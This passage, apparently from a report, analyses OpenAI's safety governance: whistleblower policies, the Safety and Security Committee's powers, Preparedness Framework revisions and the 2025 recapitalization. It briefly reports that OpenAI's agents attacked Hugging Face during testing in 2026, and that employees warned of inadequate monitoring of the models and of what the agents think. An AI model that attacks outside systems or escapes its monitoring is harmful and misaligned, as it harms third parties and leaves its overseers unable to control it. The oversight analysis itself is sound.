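In June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they protect people who report illegal conduct, and the risks these employees feared were not yet illegal. The signatories asked AI companies for a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent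 expert organization. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and the new Safety and Security Committee (SSC), but the hotline led to company staff rather than the board.

In July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements could penalize workers who raised concerns with federal regulators and required workers to waive their right to whistleblower compensation, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. In a press release from the law firm behind the complaint, Luskin (2024) called the agreements illegal. OpenAI said that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The SEC has not disclosed whether it acted on the complaint.

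The complaint was about reporting to regulators, but the same agreements could also have weakened internal reporting. Managers have more reason to take a report seriously when they know the employee can go to the government if they ignore it.

### The policy of October 2024

OpenAI published its three-page Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. It was the first leading AI developer to make such a policy public, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). Employees, officers and contract workers could raise concerns with a manager, Human Resources, the legal team or the Integrity Line. OpenAI banned retaliation against anyone who raised a concern in good faith, even if the concern turned out to be unfounded, and prohibited staff from trying to identify anonymous reporters.

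The company's response to a report depended on how it classified the concern. It investigated alleged misconduct, including violations of the law or a company policy on AI safety, and sent certain categories directly to the Audit Committee. It referred concerns about business decisions, including product launches, to the teams responsible for those subjects.

That division worked badly for the most serious safety disagreements. If an engineer thought a model was too dangerous to release but could not name a rule the release would break, her concern would, under the policy, go back to the people in charge of the launch. OpenAI did not mention the SSC as a recipient of any kind of report, although the committee had existed for five months and was responsible for safety.

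AIWI also objected to the legal team's central role. A company's lawyers have to protect the company, but an employee with evidence against its leaders may need protection from the company.

### Test summaries and breaches of the framework

Section 5.1 of version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, allows any OpenAI employee to use the company's Raising Concerns Policy to report a possible violation of the framework or a concern about how the company is applying it. OpenAI promised to track these reports, "appropriately investigate" them, and take corrective action where they were substantiated, but it did not promise to tell the board about them.

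The same section lets employees ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's (SAG's) recommendation on the model's capabilities and safeguards, though OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information. The summary is useful because it gives people outside the safety teams something to compare with what they see at work. For example, an engineer who reads that the SAG recommended a safeguard her team never built may have found a breach.

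Asking for a summary could also expose a missing review, like the one for the India test, if the employee learned that no summary existed for a model already in use.

However, OpenAI set no deadline for providing a summary, so it could arrive after the release. The summary also does not have to include Leadership's decision, so an employee who wanted to know why the chief executive had rejected a recommendation would have to find out some other way.

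### The revision of January 2026

On 12 January 2026, OpenAI replaced the policy with a 13-page version (OpenAI, 2026). The main change was a separate category for "AI Safety Concerns". The first example listed is noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework. Others include weak safeguards against known misuse and gaps in the procedures for testing or launching a model.

OpenAI prefers employees to raise these concerns in ordinary discussion first, on the grounds that they often need a lot of context. An employee who is uncomfortable with that, or whose concern isn't resolved that way, can go to the Compliance team at any time, directly or through the Integrity Line, which Compliance runs. Compliance reviews the concern with subject-matter experts. It may conclude that the appropriate people have already addressed it or are doing so, or it may escalate it to senior leadership, the SAG or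 the SSC "as appropriate". It then tells the employee that the review is over.

OpenAI's written procedure now includes the board's Safety and Security Committee, but Compliance decides whether a concern reaches it. OpenAI has published no criteria for that decision, such as a rule that any alleged breach of the Preparedness Framework goes to the committee automatically. The AI Whistleblower Initiative found no appeal process and no direct route to the committee for an employee who disagrees with the outcome.

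Compliance also has a narrow goal, which is to establish whether "the right decision makers" are deciding, or have decided, with sufficient information. This limit is sensible for a team that is not made up of AI researchers. But if Leadership read the SAG's warning and released the model anyway, Compliance could close the case, because the right people had decided with the information in front of them. The directors would not necessarily hear that an employee had objected, even though the board's power to reverse Leadership was meant for exactly this kind of decision.

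OpenAI also states that this review is not a formal investigation, which is hard to reconcile with its promise in the framework to investigate reported noncompliance. An intentional violation of a safety policy counts as misconduct and goes to investigators, but an accidental or disputed one may get only this review. Employees often won't know whether a violation was intentional, because that is one of the things an investigation is supposed to establish.

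OpenAI's procedure for misconduct reports includes timelines, but there is no deadline for safety concerns, even though a release can be days away. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and, barring unusual circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. After certain cases, including retaliation, it may check on the employee 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes. AIWI praised these timelines as a major improvement.

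At the end of a misconduct investigation, the investigator takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome. OpenAI does not say who that would be if the report were about Altman, the chief executive. It also does not list directors among the people an employee may approach. Its ban on retaliation covers anyone who raises concerns in good faith, so it probably protects an employee who writes to a director, but after Aschenbrenner's account a cautious employee would want that protection stated explicitly.

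AIWI judged that the new policy at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. It called the policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published. OpenAI told AIWI that it had started the revision before receiving the group's criticisms.

### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to AIWI, it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who reported a concern monthly during the investigation, and report on whistleblowing to officers and directors quarterly. They must also remind employees of their rights each year and handle allegations against senior leaders separately.

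The quarterly report is the most important of these for a board because directors receive it routinely, without a manager first deciding whether a concern is serious enough to pass on. It would come too late to stop most releases, but it could show directors a pattern, such as several employees complaining about the same rushed test. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy did not mention the quarterly report, the monthly updates, the annual notice or the separate handling of allegations against leaders. OpenAI may do all of this in practice, but employees could not tell from the policy.

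California's AI law protects fewer people than OpenAI's policy covers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted. The law's internal channel is for "covered employees", those responsible for addressing critical safety risks. OpenAI lets everyone use its Integrity Line, which AIWI commended, but a product engineer who uses it may be relying only on the company's promise. AIWI warns that such promises are not legally enforceable unless a company makes them so, and OpenAI's policy has no language making its promises binding.

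Federal law gives employees a reason to bypass the board. In *Digital Realty*, the Supreme Court held that the anti-retaliation rules in the Dodd-Frank financial reform act do not protect people who report only inside their company. An employee with evidence that OpenAI had broken securities law would therefore have to report it to the SEC, not just to a director, to get this protection.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill pending in Congress, would fill some of the gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with bipartisan support on 15 May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies who report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. The last category partly addresses the "Right to Warn" letter's complaint that the worst risks may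 not be illegal. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

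The table sets out the main paths open to an OpenAI employee in late 2026.

| Path | Open to | First recipient | Route to a director | Protection | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct report | All personnel | Compliance, or a manager or team the employee chooses | The Audit Committee, if the company considers the matter serious enough | OpenAI's ban on retaliation | An update, normally within 30 days |
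| Escalated AI safety concern | All personnel | Compliance | The SSC, "as appropriate" | OpenAI's ban on retaliation | Notice that the review has ended |
| Request for a test summary | Employees | Not specified | None | None specified | A summary, with no deadline |
| California's internal process | Staff responsible for critical safety risks | The company's channel | A quarterly report to directors | State law | Monthly updates during the investigation |
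| Report to a public authority | All personnel | The authority | None guaranteed | OpenAI's ban on retaliation, and any whistleblower law that applies | Up to the authority |

Reporting concerns to the government is getting easier. New York's attorney general has opened a confidential portal for workers who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. OpenAI's policy allows employees to report to any government body without telling the company first. It does not allow them to report as freely to journalists or outside researchers, except in limited circumstances under European law, and the company still prohibits disclosing trade secrets.

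### Whether employees use these channels

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many reports it receives or how many reach a director. A total would be hard to interpret, because few reports could mean that little is wrong or that employees don't trust the hotline. The number of safety concerns that Compliance sent to the SSC would be more informative.

In a November 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI pointed to its public policy for raising concerns. Anthropic and xAI answered that they had policies but did not publish them, though Anthropic has since published one. The Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. AIWI claims to have evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their employer's policy. The claim is plausible, but AIWI campaigns on the subject and has an interest in finding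 this.

Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), who saw the messages, report in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that two employees emailed top executives months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The employees warned that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that the company added no security measures. OpenAI has said that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report, according to a summary in The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

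The emails do not prove that closer monitoring would have prevented the attack. But the two employees raised a safety concern through normal business channels, as OpenAI's policy recommends, and it apparently changed nothing. It is unclear whether they also went to Compliance or to a director. If they had gone to Compliance, its reviewers could have found that senior executives already knew about the concern and had made a decision. That would have answered the policy's narrow question, and the directors might still have heard nothing until the attack.

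Employees also watch what happens to colleagues who speak up. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her dismissal had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Sayidali and colleagues, including Koch, who leads AIWI, argue that cases like hers discourage others from speaking up because almost nobody can prove retaliation.

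AIWI cites research that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This does not show that internal reporting is riskier than going to a regulator, because the figure would be the same if both routes were equally risky and more than 90 percent of whistleblowers told their employer first.

### The dismissals of October 2026

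On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside research groups OpenAI had allowed to examine its records.

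OpenAI suspected the three of telling an outside researcher about the internal designs of its models. Its security team had asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats to disappear, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The company said it dismissed them for repeatedly breaking clear rules on sensitive information. It also released an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

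The researchers dispute this. Balesni denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property. Korbak said OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI fired her over access to an executive's inbox, which she had once needed for work and had been unable to get removed. Korbak had warned internally for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think, and he believed this was the real reason he was fired, according to *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026).

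Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, since people use them for many reasons. But a company is entitled to protect its model designs, and an employee who raises safety concerns can still break a confidentiality rule. OpenAI's policy protects people who raise safety concerns and lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct. The public evidence does not show which the three did.

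Some directors may already have known about the contacts. The researchers wrote that they had communicated with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. If that is true, they had direct access to board members through a channel the policy doesn't mention, and they were fired anyway. Directors would also be able to check part of the researchers' account against their own messages and request the investigation file to check the rest.

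The three wrote an open letter, addressed to the SSC according to The Indian Express. They urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators and to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with their recommendations. It later said it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. However, METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

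At the end of October, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on its models in place until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

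## The Safety and Security Committee, from its founding to the April 2025 framework

OpenAI's full board oversaw dangerous models until May 2024. On 28 May, it gave part of that work to a new Safety and Security Committee (SSC). The SSC began as an advisory group that included Altman, and by September it had become a committee of four outside directors with some power over releases.

### The advisory committee of May 2024

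The board founded the committee in the same month that Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. The two had led OpenAI's research on controlling AI smarter than people. Leike accused the company of putting "shiny products" before safety, as TIME reported.

Four of the nine original members were directors: Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. The other five were senior OpenAI staff. Jakub Pachocki was the chief scientist and Matt Knight ran security, while Madry, Lilian Weng and John Schulman each led part of the company's safety work.

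So six of the nine worked for the company, and one of those six was the chief executive.

The committee could only make recommendations to the full board on what OpenAI called "critical safety and security decisions". Its first task was to evaluate and improve the company's processes and safeguards over 90 days. The full board would then review its recommendations, and OpenAI would publish an update on the ones it adopted, so the public might never hear about those the board rejected.

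OpenAI had recently begun training its next major model. The committee could not pause the training while it assessed whether the safeguards were good enough, although the full board could have paused it under the beta framework.

OpenAI did not promise the committee any reports. It presumably expected the five staff members to supply the information, since Madry's team already wrote the board's monthly report. The company also planned to consult outside experts and named two former cybersecurity officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin. Joyce was already advising OpenAI on security.

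Critics objected that the company was reviewing itself. SiliconANGLE (2024) described the panel as made up entirely of insiders and reported some observers' concern that there might be little or no independent oversight. IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024) relayed a similar criticism from TechCrunch. "Entirely" is an overstatement, because Taylor, D'Angelo and Seligman did not work for OpenAI, but the criticism is fair when applied to the other six. The staff members would be judging processes they ran, and Altman would be advising the board on limiting his own decisions.

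Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, wrote that Altman would lead the new team weeks after dismantling the old one. Taylor was formally the chair, but Altman's vote mattered because the committee's four directors were a majority of the seven-member board. The four could probably adopt any recommendation they agreed on without another director's vote, but if Altman disagreed, the other three needed the vote of a director from outside the committee.

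Including staff made sense because the directors knew little about how the models worked and could now question the people who tested them. But those people would have to answer in front of Altman, and even Sutskever, a director himself, had kept his criticisms from Altman the year before.

The committee's membership changed during the 90 days. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, joined in June, when he became a director. In July OpenAI moved Madry out of the preparedness job, and in August Schulman left for Anthropic, according to Obsolete, an AI industry newsletter. It is unclear whether Madry stayed on the committee.

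Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the board and the committee on 8 August (OpenAI, 2024), 72 days into the committee's 90-day review. He studies how to make AI models robust, and in 2023 his team showed that an automated method could get past the safeguards of existing models. He was the first director on the committee whose own research was on AI safety.

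### The five recommendations

OpenAI published the results on 16 September 2024, three weeks after the 90 days ended. In OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the company said it was adopting the committee's recommendations in five areas:

1. Make the committee independent, with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members.
2. Strengthen security by separating internal information more strictly, hiring more people for round-the-clock security teams and investing further in protecting research and products. OpenAI was also considering a centre where AI companies could share information about cyber threats.
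3. Be more open about safety work. OpenAI said it would look for more ways to explain this work, and pointed to its system cards, the reports it publishes on what a model can do and what risks it carries.
4. Work with outside organizations on testing and safety standards. OpenAI's examples included a project with Los Alamos National Laboratory and agreements with the US and UK AI safety institutes.
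5. Combine the company's safety frameworks into one, with clear criteria for launching a model. The committee would approve this framework.

The second, third and fourth recommendations committed OpenAI to little that outsiders could check. The company described many of the measures as things it would "explore" or "look for", or was "evaluating". Several of its examples were things it had already done. It had published system cards for years and had announced its agreement with the US institute in August.

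OpenAI also did not disclose the problems the review had found, so readers could not judge whether the published remedies were strong enough.

Separating information more strictly makes secrets harder to steal, but it also weakens oversight by making it harder for employees to notice that a safety measure is missing. A former employee told Obsolete that details about safety procedures were already "very siloed" and that the employee could never tell what the company had promised or whether it had followed through. OpenAI did not say whether the committee would be exempt from these restrictions.

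The first and fifth recommendations were more important because they changed who could make decisions. Altman, Taylor and the staff members left the committee, and the four remaining directors gained a say in releases and the framework.

### The power to delay a release

OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee model launches "along with the full board", and that this oversight included "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". It is not clear what "along with the full board" means.

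The wording could mean that the committee and the board can each delay a release. Three of the committee's four members could then hold back a model, assuming ordinary majority voting applies. Or it could mean that the committee and the board must act together. The board had grown to nine directors with Nakasone and Kolter, so a delay would need five votes. Even if all four committee members agreed, they would need one more vote from Altman, Taylor, Larry Summers, Sue Desmond-Hellmann or Fidji Simo. The committee would then add little to the power the directors already had under the beta framework.

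Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, assumed that the committee itself could delay launches. OpenAI later supported that reading in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, a February 2025 document for the Paris AI summit, where it wrote that the SSC "has the authority to delay a release" without mentioning the full board. This is fairly good evidence of what OpenAI meant, though a one-sentence summary could easily have left out a qualification. The legal source of the committee's powers is the board's written consent of 15 September 2024, not either of these documents.

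Even on the more generous reading, this is not an approval right. If the committee does nothing, OpenAI can release the model.

OpenAI also did not specify who decides that a safety concern has been addressed. If the committee decides, it can delay a model for as long as it is dissatisfied, which is close to a veto. If Leadership decides, the chief executive could end the delay by declaring the problem fixed.

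The committee's power to delay also covers only releases. Under the beta, the board could reverse any of Leadership's decisions under the framework, including a decision to continue training. OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee the processes guiding both development and deployment, but it did not mention a power to stop training or internal use. A dangerous model can do harm before its release. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, began in a test, so that power would not have helped.

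The committee had better information than in May. Leadership would brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases. It would also receive regular reports on technical assessments of current and future models, and on the results of OpenAI's post-release monitoring. Regular contact with representatives of the safety and security teams would give it another source of information, which matters because the committee is checking Leadership's decisions. The full board would get only "periodic briefings".

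OpenAI did not define a "major" release. According to Obsolete, it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. A similar judgment that a release is not major could keep it off the committee's agenda, and the members might not know about that judgment.

OpenAI did not promise to brief the committee a set number of days before a launch either. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had cut its safety testing from months to days. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that such descriptions were not "very fair" and that the company's safety practices were still rigorous. If the report was right, the committee would sometimes have had only days to read the results, ask questions and agree on a delay.

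The committee also had less help than before. Its staff members had left, and OpenAI no longer mentioned Joyce or Carlin. OpenAI announced no staff or budget for the committee, so Kolter was the only machine-learning researcher not employed by OpenAI whom the committee could definitely rely on.

### How independent the committee was

OpenAI did not explain why Altman left the committee, and a spokesperson declined to comment when Obsolete asked in April 2025. Morris thought OpenAI had removed Altman to address concerns about conflicts of interest. He certainly had a conflict, because he was responsible for the release decisions that the committee could now delay. His place on the committee had also become harder to defend that summer, after US senators wrote to him about "emerging safety concerns" at the company. But he remained a director, so he could still vote on anything that needed the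 full board.

The staff members probably had to leave because Delaware law generally allows a board to delegate its powers only to a committee of directors. A group that included employees could advise the board, but it could not have delayed a release on the board's behalf.

Tech.co's *Sam Altman Leaves OpenAI's Safety Committee but Accountability Still Questioned* (2024) contrasted OpenAI's description of the committee as "independent" with the fact that its members were existing directors, which Business Insider also noted. Any committee that exercises a board's powers is made up of directors. By "independent", companies usually mean that the committee's members do not work for the company and have no other close ties to its management. The new committee was much more independent than the old one by this standard, since none of its four members worked for OpenAI.

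However, all four had joined the committee by the end of the 90-day review, so they would be judging procedures they had helped design. A majority of the board might also have been able to replace them if they delayed an important model, because a board can usually change a committee's membership and OpenAI did not announce any protection against this.

Two of the four also had outside interests that could have conflicted with their oversight role. D'Angelo still ran Quora, which was the basis for Altman's 2023 allegation that he had a conflict of interest. Kolter was chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI safety and security start-up, and chief expert at the engineering company Bosch. A start-up like Gray Swan might want OpenAI as a customer. OpenAI disclosed both of Kolter's roles when it appointed him. A ban on such ties would exclude many of the people who understand the subject.

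A director can also be independent of the chief executive and still feel pressure to release a model. In September 2024, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation that could reach $150 billion, and the deal might have depended on a change to its corporate structure, according to a Reuters report cited by TIME. The four directors owed their duty to the charity, not the investors, but the charity's work depended on the investors' money.

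Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley had argued in The Economist in May that self-regulation without external oversight "will end up unenforceable". They had been independent directors, and their attempt to use their power had failed. Their experience makes the argument worth taking seriously, although they also had a reason to blame the structure rather than their own handling of the crisis.

### What version 2 took away from the directors

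OpenAI published version 2 of the Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. Appendix B, which covers decision-making, repeats the beta's clause on the directors almost word for word, but it gives the committee, rather than the board, visibility into the company's processes and the right to review decisions and require reports from Leadership. The clause's next sentence, about reversing a decision or ordering a different course, still refers to "the Board".

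Under a literal reading of version 2, the committee reviews decisions but only the full board can reverse them. Version 2 does not mention the committee's power to delay a release, which OpenAI had described two months earlier for the Paris summit. OpenAI may have seen no need to repeat the description, or "the Board" may include a committee acting on the board's behalf. There is no sign that OpenAI withdrew the power, but an employee who checked the framework to see who could stop a release would have found only the board mentioned.

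The difference could matter a great deal in a dispute. Suppose the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) finds on a Monday that a model's safeguards are too weak, and the chief executive accepts the risk and sets the release for Friday. If the committee can delay the release on its own, three people have to agree by Friday. If only the board can delay it, the committee has to convene all the directors, explain the technical problem to those who have not followed it, and win a majority that may have to include people who want the release.

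OpenAI also removed several of the beta's provisions for the board:

- the monthly report to the directors
- the promise to send them appropriate documents without a request
- the copy of each case that the SAG's chair sent to Leadership
- consultation with them on the SAG's members and chair
- their right to request outside audits

The committee can still require reports from Leadership, but its members have to know what to ask for. Under the beta framework, they would have received much of this information without asking.

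OpenAI had some reasonable grounds for dropping the monthly report. It was releasing models more often, and under version 2 its staff write a Capabilities Report on each covered model and, where necessary, a Safeguards Report on the model's protections. A report on a particular release is probably more useful to a director than a monthly summary. Obsolete reported that the company had also spread its preparedness work across several teams, so there may no longer have been one team to write the summary. But the new reports go to the SAG, whose recommendations go to Leadership, and OpenAI could easily have added the committee as a recipient.

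The regular reports OpenAI promised the committee in September 2024 may have replaced the monthly report in the beta framework. If so, directors may have lost little in practice. But OpenAI described those reports only in a blog post, so it could stop sending them without revising its framework.

The directors lost their consultative role in SAG appointments just as the group became more important. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had recently consolidated "all governance" of safety under the SAG, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years. OpenAI did not name the other members in the framework. Of the five employees who had sat on the committee in May 2024, only Knight and Pachocki still had the same or similar jobs, which left the directors with fewer familiar people to ask.

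Version 2 also gave the directors a less precise rule to enforce. The beta allowed a release only if the remaining risk was rated medium or lower. Version 2 requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Leadership decides whether to accept what remains. The old ratings also involved judgment, but a director who saw a High rating beside a planned release would have known that it exceeded the limit. Under version 2, the director has to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient.

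Version 2's change log lists none of these changes to the board's role. The log has 12 entries, including one about giving less priority to safety drills. Its entry on governance describes the SAG's work and does not mention the directors. Obsolete reported that version 2 went into more detail about the committee's role, but the document names the committee only twice, in the introduction and in Appendix B.

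### Whether the committee approved version 2

In September 2024, OpenAI said the committee would approve its unified safety framework. This power of approval would have been the strongest right in the arrangement.

There is no public evidence that the committee approved version 2. OpenAI's announcement of the new version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the SAG's recommendations and Leadership's final decisions but does not mention the committee. Version 2 itself contains no record of approval. Under its procedure for later changes, the SAG makes a recommendation and Leadership decides, with no step for the committee's approval.

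The committee may have approved the document at a private meeting. Or OpenAI may not have considered version 2 to be the unified framework. It called the document an update of the Preparedness Framework, which covers only the most severe risks, whereas in September it had promised an "integrated safety and security framework". But version 2 includes security requirements and criteria for launching models, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a document in this period that fits the description better.

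A right of approval would have mattered because the committee would have had to accept or refuse each of the substantial changes OpenAI made in version 2. The company stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a category for further research. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was glad to see an update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" because it had dropped an earlier promise to test models tuned to perform better in dangerous fields.

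The most contentious change allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI did not require the committee or the board to agree that they had been met. A company under commercial pressure would be making that judgment about its own competitor, which is a good reason to have directors approve it in advance.

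After the recapitalization, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and EU law. Its legal team oversees changes, and the company presents material updates to the committee "for oversight". The members can object, but OpenAI does not say that the updates need their approval.

### The four arrangements compared

The beta framework stayed in force until April 2025, so the board kept its rights under it while the committee went through its first two forms.

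| Arrangement | Who may act | On what information | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta framework, December 2023 | The board may reverse Leadership's decisions or order a different course | Monthly reports, copies of SAG cases, documents sent without a request, and reports the board asks for | Leadership's decision stands |
| Committee of May 2024 | Four directors and five employees may advise the board, which alone may act | What the employees and outside advisers tell the committee | The board receives no advice, and Leadership's decision stands |
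| Committee of September 2024 | Four outside directors may delay a release, either alone or only with the full board | Briefings from Leadership, regular technical and monitoring reports, and contact with safety and security staff | The release goes ahead |
| Version 2, April 2025 | The committee may review decisions; the board may reverse them | Visibility into processes, and reports that the committee requires from Leadership | Leadership's decision stands |

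## The committee's authority after the October 2025 recapitalization

OpenAI completed its recapitalization on 28 October 2025, six months after it published version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. After that, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belonged to the OpenAI Foundation, while a separate corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, built and sold the models. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have gone to court to block the change, but they agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions, several of which concern the committee.

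The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, sets out California's conditions. Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection the next day, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarizes its terms. The two states' conditions are nearly the same. They make the committee's authority more secure than before, because OpenAI can rewrite its framework or a blog post on its own but needs California's written consent to end the memorandum.

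### How the Foundation controls the PBC

At the closing, the Foundation held 26 percent of the PBC's stock, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the rest. Only the Foundation can appoint the PBC's directors, because it holds the Class N shares. A 26 percent stake would not normally give a holder that power by itself. The owners of the other 74 percent of the stock have no vote on who joins the board, although Fortune (2026) wrote that the nonprofit had "ceded 74% control".

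The memorandum gives the Foundation's board the "sole power" to appoint PBC directors, but it does not describe the board's power to remove them as "sole." That is because the PBC's charter also lets shareholders remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

If votes are proportional to the stakes held when the recapitalization closed, other shareholders would find it hard to remove a director against the Foundation's wishes. About nine-tenths of their votes would have to favor removal, so Microsoft could block it by siding with the Foundation. The Foundation would also choose the replacement. But its stake could shrink as the PBC issues new shares, which would make removal easier.

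The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval for certain actions, including amending its mission, selling material assets, issuing more Class N shares, or creating other shares that can vote on directors. These rights last as long as the Foundation holds its Class N shares, and the Foundation's board decides whether to give them up.

The Foundation's control depends on its directors, most of whom also direct the PBC. At the closing, the Foundation had nine directors, and all except Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, also sat on the PBC's board. By June 2026, Larry Summers was no longer listed as a director. In July, the Foundation announced that David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, were joining both boards. Paul Christiano joined only the Foundation's board in September. If nobody else has joined or left, the Foundation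 now has 11 directors, nine of whom make up the PBC's board.

OpenAI says it overlapped the boards "to avoid fragmented governance", and one group of directors can settle questions faster than two that disagree. But if the Foundation's board had to decide whether to dismiss the PBC's directors for neglecting safety, nine of the 11 people voting would be judging their own conduct.

### What the PBC's directors may consider

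The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) normally have to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. In May 2025, Not For Private Gain warned that OpenAI's new directors would therefore have no primary duty to the mission unless the PBC's charter gave them one.

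The attorneys general obtained a charter requirement for one class of decisions. Under paragraph 8 of the memorandum, the PBC's board must consider only the mission on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". On these issues, directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". Not For Private Gain confirmed that the charter contains the rule and called it the settlement's most important concession.

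If delaying a model by two months to fix a weak safeguard would cost $3 billion in sales, the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the stockholders' loss against the danger. OpenAI's directors are not allowed to consider that loss.

Directors might still count the same $3 billion as a loss to the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Taylor, who chairs both boards, argues that the company's success will make the Foundation's stake worth more and let the Foundation spend more on philanthropy. A director who agrees could say that the delay would leave less money for curing diseases, and another could say that it would let a less careful competitor take the lead. The rule probably permits both arguments, since neither relies on the stockholders' interests. The rule still helps, because a director has to defend the release as good for humanity,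 and an attorney general can later ask whether that was the real reason.

The wording of the mission matters more under such a rule. Fortune reported that OpenAI changed its mission statement six times in nine years of tax filings and had removed every reference to safety by the 2025 form. But the tax form does not control what the directors must consider, because California tied the mission to the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. The Delaware Department of Justice describes that mission as "including" the safe development and distribution of AGI, so a director who argued that the mission had nothing to do with safety would be contradicting the state's account.

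Neither OpenAI nor the states have published a definition of "safety and security issues". The phrase clearly covers a release decision, but it is less clear whether it covers the budget for safety research, a military contract or lobbying against a safety law. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule did not explicitly extend to lobbying. The PBC's board presumably judges first whether an issue is about safety, so it could avoid the stricter rule by calling a decision commercial.

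Paragraph 8 also mentions the decisions of the SSC's members, probably because several of them are also PBC directors. If a stockholder accused Adam D'Angelo, for example, of betraying the PBC by voting in the committee to halt a profitable release, he could cite that language to show that the charter required him to consider only the mission.

### The written consent and the approval contract

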